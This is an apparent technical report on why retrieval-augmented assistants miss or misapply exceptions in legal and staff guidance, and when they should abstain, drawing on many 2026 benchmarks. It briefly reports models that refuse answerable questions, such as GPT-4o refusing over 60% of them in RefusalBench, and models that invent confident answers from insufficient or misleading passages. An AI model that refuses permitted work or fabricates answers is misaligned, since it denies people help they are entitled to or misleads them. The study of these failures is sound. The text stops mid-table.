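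In *CRAwLeR*, Jalocha and Michelsen (2026) built a test of cross-references from seven long Danish legal documents and seven Polish ones. They identified passages that refer to another passage, then had a language model write questions that require both. One Danish question asks whether the state pays for free guidance for children with reduced physical or mental functioning. The answer is in section 201, under which the state pays for the consulting function "according to section 163", but only section 163 explains whom that function serves.

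The researchers removed any question that ordinary keyword or embedding search could already solve within about the first ten results, which left 158 Danish and 300 Polish questions. Because plain search fails on these by design, the test does not show how often cross-references cause misses. It is more useful for judging a remedy in which a language model writes a short description of how each passage fits into its document, and the system adds this to the passage before indexing. With these descriptions, the best recall@10 was 55% for Danish and 59% for Polish, and the best recall@1 was 16.5% and 19.3%. Some of the remaining failures may come from flawed questions, since 24 of 28 sampled Danish questions and 22 of 28 sampled Polish questions were sound.

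Jalocha and Michelsen also found that the passage with the answer often ranked below at least one passage it referred to. With embedding search, this happened in 17 of the 22 sound Polish questions. When an exception refers to its rule, an assistant with room for only a few passages could therefore receive the rule without the exception.

Repetition has the same effect. Suppose an overview page, an FAQ, the application form and two newsletters all give the 31 March deadline, while only one page mentions new schools. The five statements of the general rule could take all five places in the search results, and each would match the question well.

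### Rules that depend on the date or place

An officer handling an appeal about last year's grant application needs last year's deadline of 28 February, not the current one. The old and new pages may differ by only a few characters, so their embeddings will be almost identical. Many systems index only the current version to avoid having to choose between the two.

*Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) tested eleven language models on 209 questions about amounts and rates in French tax law that applied on a particular date. Given the current text of the correct article, the models answered 2.7% of the questions correctly on average, about the same as with no documents. When a search found the article and then selected the version in force on the relevant date, they answered 98.3% correctly.

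The low figure does not measure how often date errors happen in practice, because the researchers kept only questions that no model could answer from memory, and the current text lacked the correct value for all but one of them. The high figure is better evidence that the remedy works, although the conditions were favourable. Each question was tied to a single date, and 175 of the 209 named the article. An officer who asks "Was Birchwood's application late?" may give neither a date nor an article.

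Selecting the version in force is not always enough, because an amendment may come with transitional provisions that keep the old rule in effect for some cases. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, measured the effect of one such provision. When South Korea changed its tests for small and medium enterprises in 2015, companies that qualified under the old tests kept their status until 31 March 2018. This provision is in the addenda at the end of the decree, along with many provisions that have expired.

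Bae wrote the rules as a computer program and compared its output with the status that 1,677 listed companies gave in their annual reports, covering 10,901 company-years. For 2015 to 2017, its output matched 83–86% of the reports without the transitional provision and 89–90% with it. The companies assessed their own status, so some of the remaining mismatches may be their mistakes.

A simple rule for finding relevant addenda, based largely on their age and any stated end date, found 52% of them. A program that read each addendum article by article found all of them, though Bae wrote the answer key after building the program. Four language models then wrote their own versions of the rules from different selections of the law. In the comparison Bae planned in advance, no selection was better across all four models. Some models had already learned the relevant law or reached the same result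 through a different provision.

Where a model did neither, the missing provision had a large effect. For companies that the transitional provision covered in 2015, programs written by Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with 93.5% of the reports when the search had followed references and included addenda, but with 34.8% when the search had used a fixed list of the main provisions. An organisation's internal guidance is much less likely than a national statute to be in a model's training data, so a retrieval miss would probably do more harm there.

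Similarity search has the same difficulty with place as with date. If England and Wales have nearly identical grant pages with different deadlines, it has little basis for choosing between them. It can also return sources at the wrong level of authority. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the search returned regulations and departmental rules about penalties when the answer was in a higher-ranking statute. Labels for date, place and authority let the system filter passages directly if the question or the user's profile supplies those facts.

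### Retrieval on rare medical cases

The largest test of rare cases among these studies suggests that retrieval is useful for unusual questions, despite the mechanisms above. Lee and colleagues built OGCaReBench, a set of 639 questions about patients whose cases fall outside standard clinical guidelines. The questions come from published case reports, with details altered so that they do not just repeat the source, and physicians checked every question. The assistant searches 53,617 case reports and must name the appropriate next step, such as a test or treatment, in its own words. An automated judge grades the answers, and it agreed with physicians on 93 of 100.

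Most of the search methods ranked the right report first for fewer than half of the questions. The best method, an embedding model called BGE-large, had a recall@1 of 64.3%, a recall@5 of 82.9% and a recall@10 of 87.5%.

Even so, retrieval improved the answers. GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the test, answered 56.0% of the questions correctly without retrieval and 82.2% with five retrieved reports. All nine models improved when given one report. Lee and colleagues also ran an oracle test, in which they gave each model the correct report.

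| Model | No retrieval | One report | Three reports | Five reports | Oracle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56.0% | 76.8% | 81.1% | 82.2% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.6% | 71.8% | 74.3% | 76.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 51.2% | 71.0% | 73.7% | 74.0% | 84.4% |
| MedGemma (27B) | 37.1% | 63.4% | 64.0% | 59.8% | 78.7% |

These results narrow the claim that retrieval assistants fail on unusual questions. Retrieval closed more than three-quarters of the gap between GPT-5.2's unaided score and its score in the oracle test, so rarity alone did not make the search fail.

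Exceptions in staff guidance may still be harder to find. The medical collection contained only case reports, so no general guidelines competed with the right report. The questions also averaged about 480 tokens and gave the search many clinical details to match, far more than a question like "Can we still apply in May?" would.

GPT-5.2 answered 17.8% of the questions wrongly when given five retrieved reports, and still answered 10.2% wrongly in the oracle test, when given the correct report. Perfect search would therefore remove fewer than half of the errors it makes with retrieved reports.

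Lee and colleagues used a language model, with manual spot checks, to sort the errors in the oracle test into five types:

- **Answering a different task.** The model understood the report but did more than the question asked, for example by adding a later treatment to the immediate next step.
- **Not using the report.** In one case the model recommended a scan that the patient had already had.
- **The wrong level of detail.** One answer was "conversion surgery" where the report specified removal of part of the jejunum, a section of the small intestine.
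- **The wrong stage.** The model gave a step from another point in the procedure.
- **A lost condition.** The answer left out a necessary qualifier or component.

The first type accounted for more than 40% of the errors of GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Claude models. Some of these answers might be acceptable in practice. For example, one model recommended urgent angiography, an X-ray examination of the blood vessels, followed by a procedure to stop the bleeding. The judge marked this wrong because the expected answer was only to arrange the angiography. Failure to use the report was more common in specialised medical models and made up 35.3% of MedGemma's errors. For staff guidance, the lost condition is the most worrying type, because an exception is often a condition of this kind.

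The two "deep research" systems, which plan and run their own series of searches, did badly even though they could search the same reports. DR Tulu answered 19.9% of questions correctly, and OpenAI's o4-mini-deep-research answered 53.5%. By comparison, o4-mini answered 51.8% correctly with no retrieval and 77.8% with three reports from an ordinary search. These results show that more searching does not guarantee a better answer, but both systems are old by current standards, so their scores are weak evidence about newer agents.

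Retrieval does not help on every subject. In *TriageRAG*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) gave five retrieved passages to Qwen3-4B, a small language model. Its average accuracy rose by 9.3 points in medicine but fell by 2.1 points in science and 4.4 in computer science. Irrelevant passages can make a model miss a question it would otherwise answer correctly. Retrieval may therefore help more on rare questions than on common ones.

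### Which remedies work

**Hybrid search and re-ranking.** The table shows recall@5 for several remedies that Liu and colleagues compared on the same questions.

| Search method | Public questions | Public dialogues | Regulators' training | Japanese bar exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword (BM25) | 37.5% | 13.7% | 72.3% | 73.9% |
| Embeddings (bge-m3) | 47.5% | 23.6% | 72.5% | 73.4% |
| Hybrid of these two | 45.7% | 20.5% | 77.8% | 79.8% |
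| Hybrid with re-ranking | 48.8% | 23.2% | 73.4% | 81.2% |
| Best of three methods that adapt or repeat the search | 39.1% | 15.6% | 71.3% | 75.7% |
| LexPath | 56.3% | 32.5% | 93.0% | 86.2% |

Hybrid search scored five or six points higher than embeddings on the two professional collections and two or three points lower on the public ones. It is a sensible default for staff who use official terms.

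Re-ranking is less dependable. It lowered the hybrid's score on the regulators' questions by more than four points. In Lee and colleagues' tests, a medical re-ranker barely changed the recall@10 of the best search method, and a general one cut it by more than a third. Cymbler and colleagues found no benefit either. A team should therefore test re-ranking on its own exception questions before adopting it.

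LexPath adds legal terms to the question, uses an embedding model trained on legal questions, and favours articles whose function matches the question, such as a definition or a penalty. The embedding model contributed the most. By itself, it raised recall@5 on the public questions from 46.0% to 55.3% and took 0.3 seconds per search, compared with about ten seconds for the full system. Its training included wrong articles that resembled the right one, and a search must make the same distinction to find exceptions.

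A search model needs good training data. Varshney and Yadav trained one on the questions for which it had missed the source passage, and its recall@5 in medicine fell from 48% to 34%. A language model had written those questions, and many were not specific to one passage. Liu and colleagues had questions with known correct articles. Few organisations will have such questions for their own guidance unless their experts help to write them.

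A system can record which passages cite each other and retrieve them together. For exceptions, it needs to follow these links in both directions, because an annex that disapplies paragraph 2 will cite paragraph 2, but paragraph 2 may not mention the annex. Bae's search did this. Liu and colleagues used links more simply, adding graph information to an embedding model, and raised recall@5 by between zero and six points. An alternative is to describe a passage's context, as in CRAwLeR, but this works only if the description adds new information. For all four of the sound Polish questions that both search methods missed, the description just paraphrased the passage or otherwise added no useful context.

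The evidence conflicts on whether repeated search by an agent helps. The agent that Esfandiarpoor and colleagues tested beat a single search, but the deep-research systems did badly on OGCaReBench, and the adaptive methods in the table scored below plain embeddings on three of the four collections. An agent also needs a reason to keep searching, and a sentence that gives a clear deadline of 31 March contains no sign that new schools have a different one. Developers could instruct the agent to search for exceptions to every rule it finds, although none of these studies tested that instruction by itself.

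If the knowledge base is small enough, the assistant can skip the search and read everything. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 profiles and all 1,000 questions from the small version of LIMIT, and it answered every question correctly. The best embedding model found fewer than 60% of the correct profiles in its first two results.

However, longer inputs can make answers worse. Cymbler and colleagues found that the full text of long tax articles produced worse answers than relevant extracts. On OGCaReBench, GPT-5.2 improved as it received more reports, but MedGemma did worse with five reports than with three, and two models with small context windows did worse with three than with one.

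A compromise is to search by passage and then give the model the whole document that contains the best match, as Lee and colleagues did with case reports averaging about 2,700 tokens. If the search finds the general rule for the grant, the model also receives any exception in the same document, however it is worded. The system still needs a link or a separate search to find an exception in a separate annex.

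## Why a model can read the exception and still not apply it

Better search helps only if the model uses what the search finds. In the OGCaReBench oracle test, GPT-5.2 still answered 10.2% of questions wrongly when given the correct case report. A model fails in the same way when it leaves an exception out of its answer even though the clause is in its input. The answer may quote a real rule accurately, so the reader has no sign that a clause is missing. *From Statute to Control Flow* calls this "silent scope omission".

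How often a model fails to apply an exception it has read depends on the model and on the length of the rules. By spring 2026 the best models made few errors on a single short rule with several layers of exceptions, but many more on policies with dozens of interacting rules. In some of those errors, the model applied an exception where it should not have.

### The grant rule as a formula

Four yes-or-no facts decide whether a school applied for the grant in time:

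- M: it applied by 31 March
- J: it applied by 30 June
- N: it opened since 1 January
- T: it belongs to a trust that already claims

The whole rule is then:

in time = M or (J and N and not T)

For both Ashgrove and Birchwood, M is false and J and N are true, so the answer depends on T. T is true for Ashgrove, which is late, and false for Birchwood, which is in time.

The formula shows every condition at once, whereas in the original text each clause changes the effect of an earlier one. Ordinary deductive logic is monotonic, meaning that an extra premise never removes a conclusion already proved. Defeasible rules lack this property, so each clause added to the grant rule can reverse the answer for Ashgrove, and does. A model therefore has to go back and narrow the general rule, so that 31 March applies only to schools outside the exception, instead of treating the general rule as settled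 and the exception as an extra detail.

Exception depth counts only the longest chain of clauses in which each overrides the one before, so five separate exceptions to the same rule still give a depth of 1. A depth of 2, like that of the grant rule, is common in everyday rules. *RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop that refunds items within seven days, except opened items, unless they are defective.

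### Quoting a clause and connecting it

NormBench, the benchmark in *From Statute to Control Flow*, tests whether models can work out which clause overrides which. It has 2,290 provisions from Chinese laws and local policies, US tax law, the EU's data protection regulation and corporate terms. Of these, 1,790 are distinct, and the other 500 are official English translations of Chinese provisions in the set.

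The model must convert each provision into branches, each with a condition, its consequence and the exact words that support them. The branch for the general rule must explicitly exclude the cases that an exception covers. The attachment score measures whether the model linked the pieces correctly, combining the share of its links that are right with the share of the right links it found. A perfect score is 1.

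| Model | No exception (depth 0) | One layer (depth 1) | Two or more layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

Deeper provisions also tend to be longer, but models still did worse on nested exceptions when the researchers compared provisions of similar length.

Models were much better at quoting than at connecting. The provision supported about 79% of the text that GPT-5.2 pointed to, while its attachment score over the whole test was only 0.22. The grant rule shows why this matters. Suppose a model quotes all three clauses correctly but attaches the one about trusts to the whole rule instead of to the exception. It would then be using this formula:

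in time = (M or (J and N)) and not T

This gives the right answer for Ashgrove and Birchwood, but it turns away a long-established school in a claiming trust that applied in February, well before the deadline. The model's citations would look correct in all three cases.

These scores measure how closely a model's links match the annotators' links, not how many questions it would answer correctly. A link can fail because the model chose slightly different words, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.22 even on provisions with no exceptions. People also find the task hard, and on complex provisions pairs of legally trained annotators initially produced the same attachment structure 65.9% of the time. A separate score for the overall arrangement of the exceptions, which ignores the exact words, did not fall with depth for any of the three models. Some of the drop in the table therefore reflects trouble locating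 the right words, not a failure to notice that one clause overrides another.

The translated provisions give another sign of unreliable reading. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Chinese and English, but it often produced different structures for the two versions of a provision, with an average agreement of 0.38 out of 1. Some translations had weakened the cues that show which clause an exception modifies.

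A model may fail to apply an exception because it matches the wording of the question to a passage without working through the passage's conditions. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) traced how information moved through two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, as they answered questions that draw on several passages. For correct answers, the information passed through longer chains of internal steps, with more of the processing in the middle layers. Wrong answers relied more on early layers, which suggests the models were matching surface wording. Such matching would favour the general rule, since it often resembles the question more closely than the exception does. However, the study didn't test exceptions, and larger models may work differently.

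### Final answers on nested exceptions

*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) measured final answers instead of structure. All three authors work for Aethis, which develops the rule engine that the study compares with language models, so they have a commercial interest in the models' failures. They have published their test cases, prompts and results for others to check.

Their most informative test uses an invented law on spacecraft crews. Applicants need 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt from this requirement, unless the mission is orbital. Anyone with at least 1,000 hours is exempt regardless of age or mission. The models received the full text of the law and the applicant's details as labelled fields, so errors could not be due to a bad search or a vague question.

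| Model | Correct out of 68, March 2026 | Correct out of 68, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68 | Not retested |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not tested | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 | 60 |
| GPT-5-mini | 51 | Not retested |

All seven of Claude Opus 4.6's errors in March were refusals of eligible applicants. One was a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence. The model seemed to treat the exemption for experienced pilots as dependent on age. The researchers ran each case ten more times, and the model got none of the 70 trials right, so asking again or taking a majority vote would not have caught these errors. However, the trials cover only seven cases from one invented law, so they are weak evidence of how often the model drops exceptions elsewhere. The same model correctly answered all 43 questions about the real English-language requirements for British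 citizenship, which have several alternative routes but no deep chain of exceptions.

By April, most of the failures had disappeared, although the model name, prompt and test software were the same. Simpson and colleagues conclude that the model had changed without notice. Some caution is sensible, because they had already corrected one result after finding that their test software had cut off some answers, and withdrawn another that they could not reproduce. Whatever the cause, the March score no longer described the system in April, which is a good reason to retest after model updates.

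The researchers also tried a corrective prompt, which told the model to consider each exemption independently and warned it about chains of exceptions. With this prompt, Claude Opus 4.6's wrong refusals fell from 7 to 4, but its wrong approvals rose from 0 to 20, and its accuracy dropped from 90% to 65%. It now approved applicants with 499 hours and older applicants for orbital missions, for whom the law withdraws the age exemption. GPT-5.4 made just one error with the same prompt. This was only one prompt, and a better one might reduce wrong refusals without adding wrong approvals. But a team that tested this prompt only on eligible applicants would have seen an improvement and missed the wrong approvals.

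For a harder test, the researchers wrote 20 cases about an insurance policy for construction projects, with up to five successive modifications to one exclusion. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 18 correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each answered 19. All three wrongly approved the same claim, which the policy excludes. GPT-5.4 got it right only when set to reason before answering. One case is weak evidence, and the person who wrote the expected answers was not a lawyer and did not have an insurance specialist check them.

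### Policies with many interacting rules

A staff assistant rarely works from one simple rule. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested models on policies that restrict what a chatbot may say. The model reads a conversation and a policy, and must list every rule that the chatbot broke. The answer is an exact match only if it lists all of those rules and no others.

The benchmark has three levels of 1,000 policies each. In the first, each rule applies independently. The second adds exceptions, which can waive another rule, and conditional rules, which can make another rule stricter. The third rewrites policies of this kind in an invented framework's terms, so the model can't rely on familiar ideas about safety. The table shows exact matches for GPT-5.5, both when it read the full policy and when it judged one rule at a time with the relevant parts of the policy already gathered.

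| Level | Average rules per policy | Full policy at once | One rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 16 | 54.0% | 47.8% |
| With exceptions and conditional rules | 29 | 35.3% | 51.5% |
| In an invented framework | 33 | 12.9% | 12.1% |

Longer lists of rules lower an exact-match score even without exceptions, so the fall from 54.0% to 35.3% doesn't by itself show that exceptions are harder to apply. If errors on different rules were independent, both scores would correspond to about 96% accuracy per rule. The sources of the errors are better evidence, because exceptions made up less than a fifth of the rules at the second level but were the largest source of errors there for most models.

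Judging one rule at a time raised the second-level score by 16 points. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be keeping track of which exceptions affect which rule. This is fairly encouraging for a retrieval-augmented assistant, which can place a rule and its exceptions next to each other in the prompt if the search finds them all.

More reasoning also helped. On a measure that gives credit for near misses, GPT-5.5 scored 5.5 points higher at the second level and 14.5 points higher at the third with its highest reasoning setting than with a low one, but the setting made little difference on independent rules. Agent software, which lets a model work through a task in steps, raised Claude Opus 4.7's exact matches at the second level from 33.3% to 41.1% on a subset of the cases.

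The absolute scores warrant some caution. Zhang and colleagues used language models to write the policies and choose the correct labels by majority vote. Experts agreed with more than 90% of a sample of these labels, so a few apparent model errors may be labeling errors. The study also reports no human scores on the same task.

### Exceptions applied where they should not be

Models also apply exceptions when the facts do not meet the conditions for them. Zhang and colleagues closely examined a sample of GPT-5.5's exception errors and found that this type was the most common, at 43%.

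In one example, an exception waived a rule if the user asked only about the ethical tension between religious freedom and child welfare, and not for practical criteria. The user asked one question about that tension but also asked for detailed criteria for identifying abuse. GPT-5.5 identified the ethical question and applied the exception, even though the word "exclusively" in the policy should have ruled it out.

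In the grant example, the equivalent error is telling Ashgrove that it has until 30 June because it is new. The 20 wrong approvals after the corrective prompt and the three models' approvals of the insurance claim are errors in the same direction. Telling a model to look harder for exceptions could therefore replace some wrong refusals with wrong approvals, which may be more expensive.

### Real rules and newer models

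*DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) uses rules closer to those that professional staff apply. Its 6,232 tasks cover US federal tax, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law, and each task supplies the relevant rules and facts. On 35 hard tax calculations, the best model that answered directly, Claude Sonnet 4.5, got 41.2% right. It also had the best direct score on 78 hard yes-or-no housing questions, with 32.1 out of 100 on a measure that weights yes and no answers equally. These scores do not isolate exceptions, because the tasks also require arithmetic and choosing the right rule. They also do not represent performance on typical questions, because the researchers selected the hard sets to separate strong models.

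A more recent benchmark supports the same conclusion. In August 2026, Yu and colleagues published results for 11 models on 96 scenarios, each depending on five complicated rules. The best model earned about 54% of the available marks when the rules came from one source and 50% when they came from several. The marks cover the quality of the reasoning as well as the conclusion. The researchers made the rules artificially complex by adding conditions, exceptions and conflicts in five rounds, so most staff manuals would be easier.

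The latest models in the detailed exception results above are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and developers have since released stronger ones. Those models probably apply exceptions more reliably, given how quickly the spacecraft failures disappeared and how much extra reasoning helped on the complex policies, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. The short, explicit rules that Claude Opus 4.6 failed to apply in March are now a weak test of a leading model. The tested models made far more errors on long policies with many interacting rules.

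Staff assistants often have to be fast and cheap, however, so an organisation may not use a leading model. The cheaper models in these tests did much worse, so results for a developer's best model are a poor guide to its cheaper ones. GPT-5-mini got a quarter of the spacecraft cases wrong in the same month that GPT-5.4 got them all right. On an expanded set of 74 insurance cases in April, GPT-4.1-mini made nine errors and GPT-5.4 made none.

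### Encoding rules as executable logic

Another remedy is to have ordinary software apply the rule. In 1986, researchers encoded the British Nationality Act in Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. In the current version, a language model drafts the program from the guidance, experts test it, and the software applies it to each case. For the grant, the program would contain the formula for "in time". It would check every condition each time, including any exceptions it contains, and always give the same answer for the same facts.

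Simpson and colleagues report that their engine answered all 225 of their main test cases correctly, but that result is close to automatic because the answer key came from the same formal rules that the engine runs. Their external test is more useful because it uses 949 cases from LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks. In this test, a language model first extracts the facts from each case. The engine with Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 94.8% right, compared with 91.8% for Sonnet 4.6 alone and 92.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 alone.

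The engine's advantage was largest on three tasks that the researchers chose because they combine several conditions. On the 99 cases in those tasks, the engine scored 97%, Claude Opus 4.7 89% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 76%. The researchers had also refined the engine's rules for these tasks while looking at the test cases, which favours the engine. On six randomly drawn tasks, most of which apply a single clause, all three systems scored between 93% and 95%. Encoding therefore seems to help most when a rule has several interacting conditions, and to help less as the language model improves.

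Results are much less consistent when a model writes a new program for every question. Dou and colleagues compared models' direct answers with answers from Prolog programs the models wrote, with and without worked examples in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the hard sets.

| Model and task | Direct answer | Program, no examples | Program, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
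| o3, tax | 33.5% | 44.4% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.2, tax | 20.7% | 27.6% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, tax | 41.2% | 21.9% | 21.6% |
| o3, baggage fees | 37.8% | 18.5% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.2, baggage fees | 29.9% | 2.5% | 77.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, baggage fees | 6.2% | 5.7% | 85.8% |

With worked examples, programs were far better than direct answers on baggage fees but worse on tax. The tax set is small, so its figures are uncertain by roughly 10 to 16 points either way. The gap on baggage fees is much too large to be chance.

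In housing law, over 90% of the failed programs applied the wrong rule. In the tax calculations, the most common problem was a wrong fact, such as an incorrect filing status. In baggage fees, most errors involved arithmetic or thresholds. The software ran these programs exactly as written, so it reproduced the model's mistakes.

An organisation that encodes its rules once, with expert review, can catch many of these errors before anyone uses the program. But if nobody consults the annex that contains an exception, the program will lack it, just as one version of Bae's program lacked the Korean transitional provision. The person or model that encodes the text can also attach a clause to the wrong rule. The faulty grant formula above would pass a test on Ashgrove and Birchwood but turn away every early applicant from a claiming trust. Such an error is at least consistent, so one complaint can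 lead to a permanent correction.

A program can also be given the wrong facts. It needs a yes or no for "opened since 1 January", and someone has to decide which applies to the merged school. If a language model decides, the program will treat the model's guess as a fact. The rule itself may also be unclear. Annotators marked 8.6% of the provisions in NormBench as ambiguous, mostly because the text does not settle which of two overlapping clauses prevails. A program that picks one clause gives a definite answer even though the guidance does not.

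A lighter option is to give the language model an outline of the rule's logic along with the text. *From Statute to Control Flow* tested this with automatically generated outlines. On legal questions whose answers depended on an exception, DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy rose from 25.7% to 32.0%, but accuracy fell from 42.2% to 38.0% for GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model. The outlines contained errors, so outlines checked by experts might work better.

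Encoding is most worthwhile for rules that have clear conditions, change rarely and decide many cases, such as deadlines and eligibility thresholds. For the grant, the assistant could ask for the opening date, the application date and the trust's status, run the program, and show the clauses behind the result. Encoding doesn't suit guidance that depends on judgement, or on words such as "reasonable" and "exceptional", because the hard part is deciding whether the condition holds.

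## Questions the knowledge base cannot settle

When the documents do not settle a question, the assistant should decline to answer all or part of it, but only saying "I can't answer that" is rarely the most useful response. What the user needs depends on why the documents are insufficient.

### Four situations

| Situation | Question about the school grant | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| The guidance is silent | "How many days after approval does the grant arrive?" | Decline, and explain that the guidance does not cover payment times |
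| The guidance leaves the matter to judgement | "Does a school formed by a merger in February count as new?" | Refer the user to whoever can decide, and quote the clause at issue |
| Sources conflict | "When is the deadline for new schools?", when the guidance gives 30 June and the application form gives 31 May | Show both dates, with their sources |
| The question omits a deciding fact | "Can my school apply in May?" | Ask when the school opened and, if it is new, whether its trust already claims |

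When the guidance does not address a question, a model may treat the omission as a "no". Leung and colleagues asked their system how much a company had raised through large-scale financing in December 2018. The passages covered 2018 but did not mention fundraising, and the system answered that the company had raised nothing. An omission does mean "no" if the guidance presents a list as complete, so the assistant also has to check for such lists.

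Questions of judgement need a person with the authority to answer them. More searching might find a page on payment times, but it won't answer the merger question until someone has decided it. The assistant can still point out which facts are likely to matter.

Before reporting a conflict, the assistant should check whether one source has replaced or outranks the other, and whether the apparent conflict is only a rule and its exception. The grant rule gives both 31 March and 30 June as deadlines, and an assistant that called these contradictory would send staff to resolve a problem that does not exist. Assistants can also miss real conflicts. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a test of how models use retrieved evidence, many models relied on one source when the evidence was contradictory, although Claude Sonnet 4 noticed the inconsistency every time.

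If the question omits a fact, a conditional answer can save the user a step: "Yes, if the school opened since 1 January and its trust does not already claim. Otherwise the deadline was 31 March." But unless the search has returned the exception, the assistant cannot tell that the opening date matters, and the question appears complete.

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can tell such situations apart. It started with questions that leading models answered correctly, then altered the question or the passages to introduce one of six flaws, including missing information, contradiction and ambiguity. The model had to answer if it still could, and otherwise refuse and give the right reason. The best model refused for the right reason 73.0% of the time with a single document and 47.4% with several. GPT-4o missed 4.3% of the single-document cases that called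 for a refusal, but it gave the right reason for only about half of its refusals and wrongly refused more than 60% of the answerable questions. These models are now old, but the distinction still matters for staff guidance, since an assistant that misidentifies the problem may ask for an opening date when it should refer the user to the grants team.

### Why related passages encourage an answer

A search returns its top k passages even when none of them contains the answer. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, contrast this with a web cache, which reports a miss when it does not have the page. The model therefore receives passages about the right subject, often containing the right names, with no sign that the search failed.

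Shared wording is a poor guide to whether a passage answers a question. Chen and colleagues took pairs of questions, one answerable from a passage and one not, and scored each question by how many of its words appeared in the passage. The score picked out the answerable question 99% of the time when the other question was about something unrelated, but only 57% of the time when the other question was written about the same passage, close to the 50% expected by chance. When staff ask a question that the guidance can't answer, it is usually of the second kind, because staff ask about subjects that the guidance covers.

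When the documents don't contain the answer, the model may build one from whatever passages it retrieves. Leung and colleagues asked which stock exchange a fictional retailer was listed on, which the documents did not say. The top passages mentioned New York for other reasons, and the system answered "The New York Stock Exchange".

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, ICLR 2025) is the main study of this effect. It defines a question's context, meaning the passages given to the model, as sufficient if it supports some plausible answer, and insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. Applying this definition does not require knowing the correct answer, so a system can do it while in use. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model, judged sufficiency correctly for 93% of 115 examples that people had labelled.

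Joren and colleagues then used it to sort about 1,450 questions from three public datasets and compared how models responded with and without retrieved passages. Without passages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions and Gemini 1.5 Pro on all of them. With passages, the rates fell to 52% and 18.6%. Much of that drop is desirable because the passages often contained the answer. The results for the 52 human-labelled examples with insufficient context are more worrying.

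| Model | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |

On the larger datasets, leading models answered 35–62% of questions correctly even when the context was insufficient, partly from what they had learned in training. Joren and colleagues therefore advise against always refusing when the context is insufficient. That advice is less persuasive for internal guidance. A model is unlikely to have seen such guidance in training, and staff could not check an answer that came from the model's memory.

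Later studies found similar behaviour, mostly in small models. Chen and colleagues told 12 models with up to 32 billion parameters to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of such questions. The most cautious, Phi-4, also refused 18.3% of the questions it could have answered.

Misleading passages seem to be worse than missing ones. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested three small models on the same questions with different kinds of passages. The models abstained much less often when passages were misleading than when evidence was missing, in all 30 combinations of model, dataset and instructions. Telling the models to abstain helped but did not eliminate the difference. For a grants assistant, last year's deadline page would be a misleading passage.

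Training a model to abstain is also difficult. Joren and colleagues trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on 2,000 examples. In 400 of them, the context was insufficient and the target answer was "I don't know". On one dataset, its abstentions fell from 11.8% to 2.2% of questions and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%.

An alternative is to have a separate program judge whether the passages are sufficient before the main model answers. Chen and colleagues' program ranked the sufficient version of an example above the insufficient version 84% of the time, compared with 78% for a leading model given the same task. The program took about 37 milliseconds per question.

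A sufficiency check can catch a question that the guidance does not cover, but it will probably pass one for which the search has missed an exception. Suppose an officer asks for Birchwood's deadline and the search returns the general rule but not Birchwood's exception. The passage gives a plausible answer, 31 March, so it meets Joren and colleagues' definition of sufficient context.

### Questions with a false premise

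An officer who knows only the general rule might write, "Birchwood missed the 31 March deadline. How does it appeal?" The guidance does settle this question. Birchwood has until 30 June, so it does not need to appeal. The assistant should correct the premise and quote the exception.

This is one of the few chances an assistant has to catch an exception that staff do not know about. It is easy to miss, because a search for the officer's words will favour passages about appeals. The assistant could then describe the appeals process accurately and still reinforce the officer's mistake. To avoid this, it needs to search separately for any claim in the question that the guidance could confirm or contradict.

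*RefusalBench* lists false premises as one of six flaws and gives the example of a question about a company's non-existent "Mars division". The assistant is expected to refuse and identify the false premise. That response would be incomplete for the officer, who also needs the correct deadline. Joren and colleagues left out the false-premise questions from one of their datasets, so their figures do not cover this problem.

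### The trade-off between coverage and error

An assistant that abstains needs two measures:

coverage = questions answered ÷ all questions

error among answered = wrong answers ÷ questions answered

Coverage or error rate alone is easy to improve, because an assistant can reach full coverage by answering everything and may avoid all errors by answering only the easiest question. If the guidance does not settle a question and the assistant answers without saying so, the answer counts as wrong.

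Many systems control the trade-off with a confidence threshold. The system estimates the probability that its answer is correct and abstains if the estimate is too low. As an invented example, suppose an assistant drafts answers to 100 questions, 25 of them wrong:

| Confidence | Drafts | Wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 40 | 2 |
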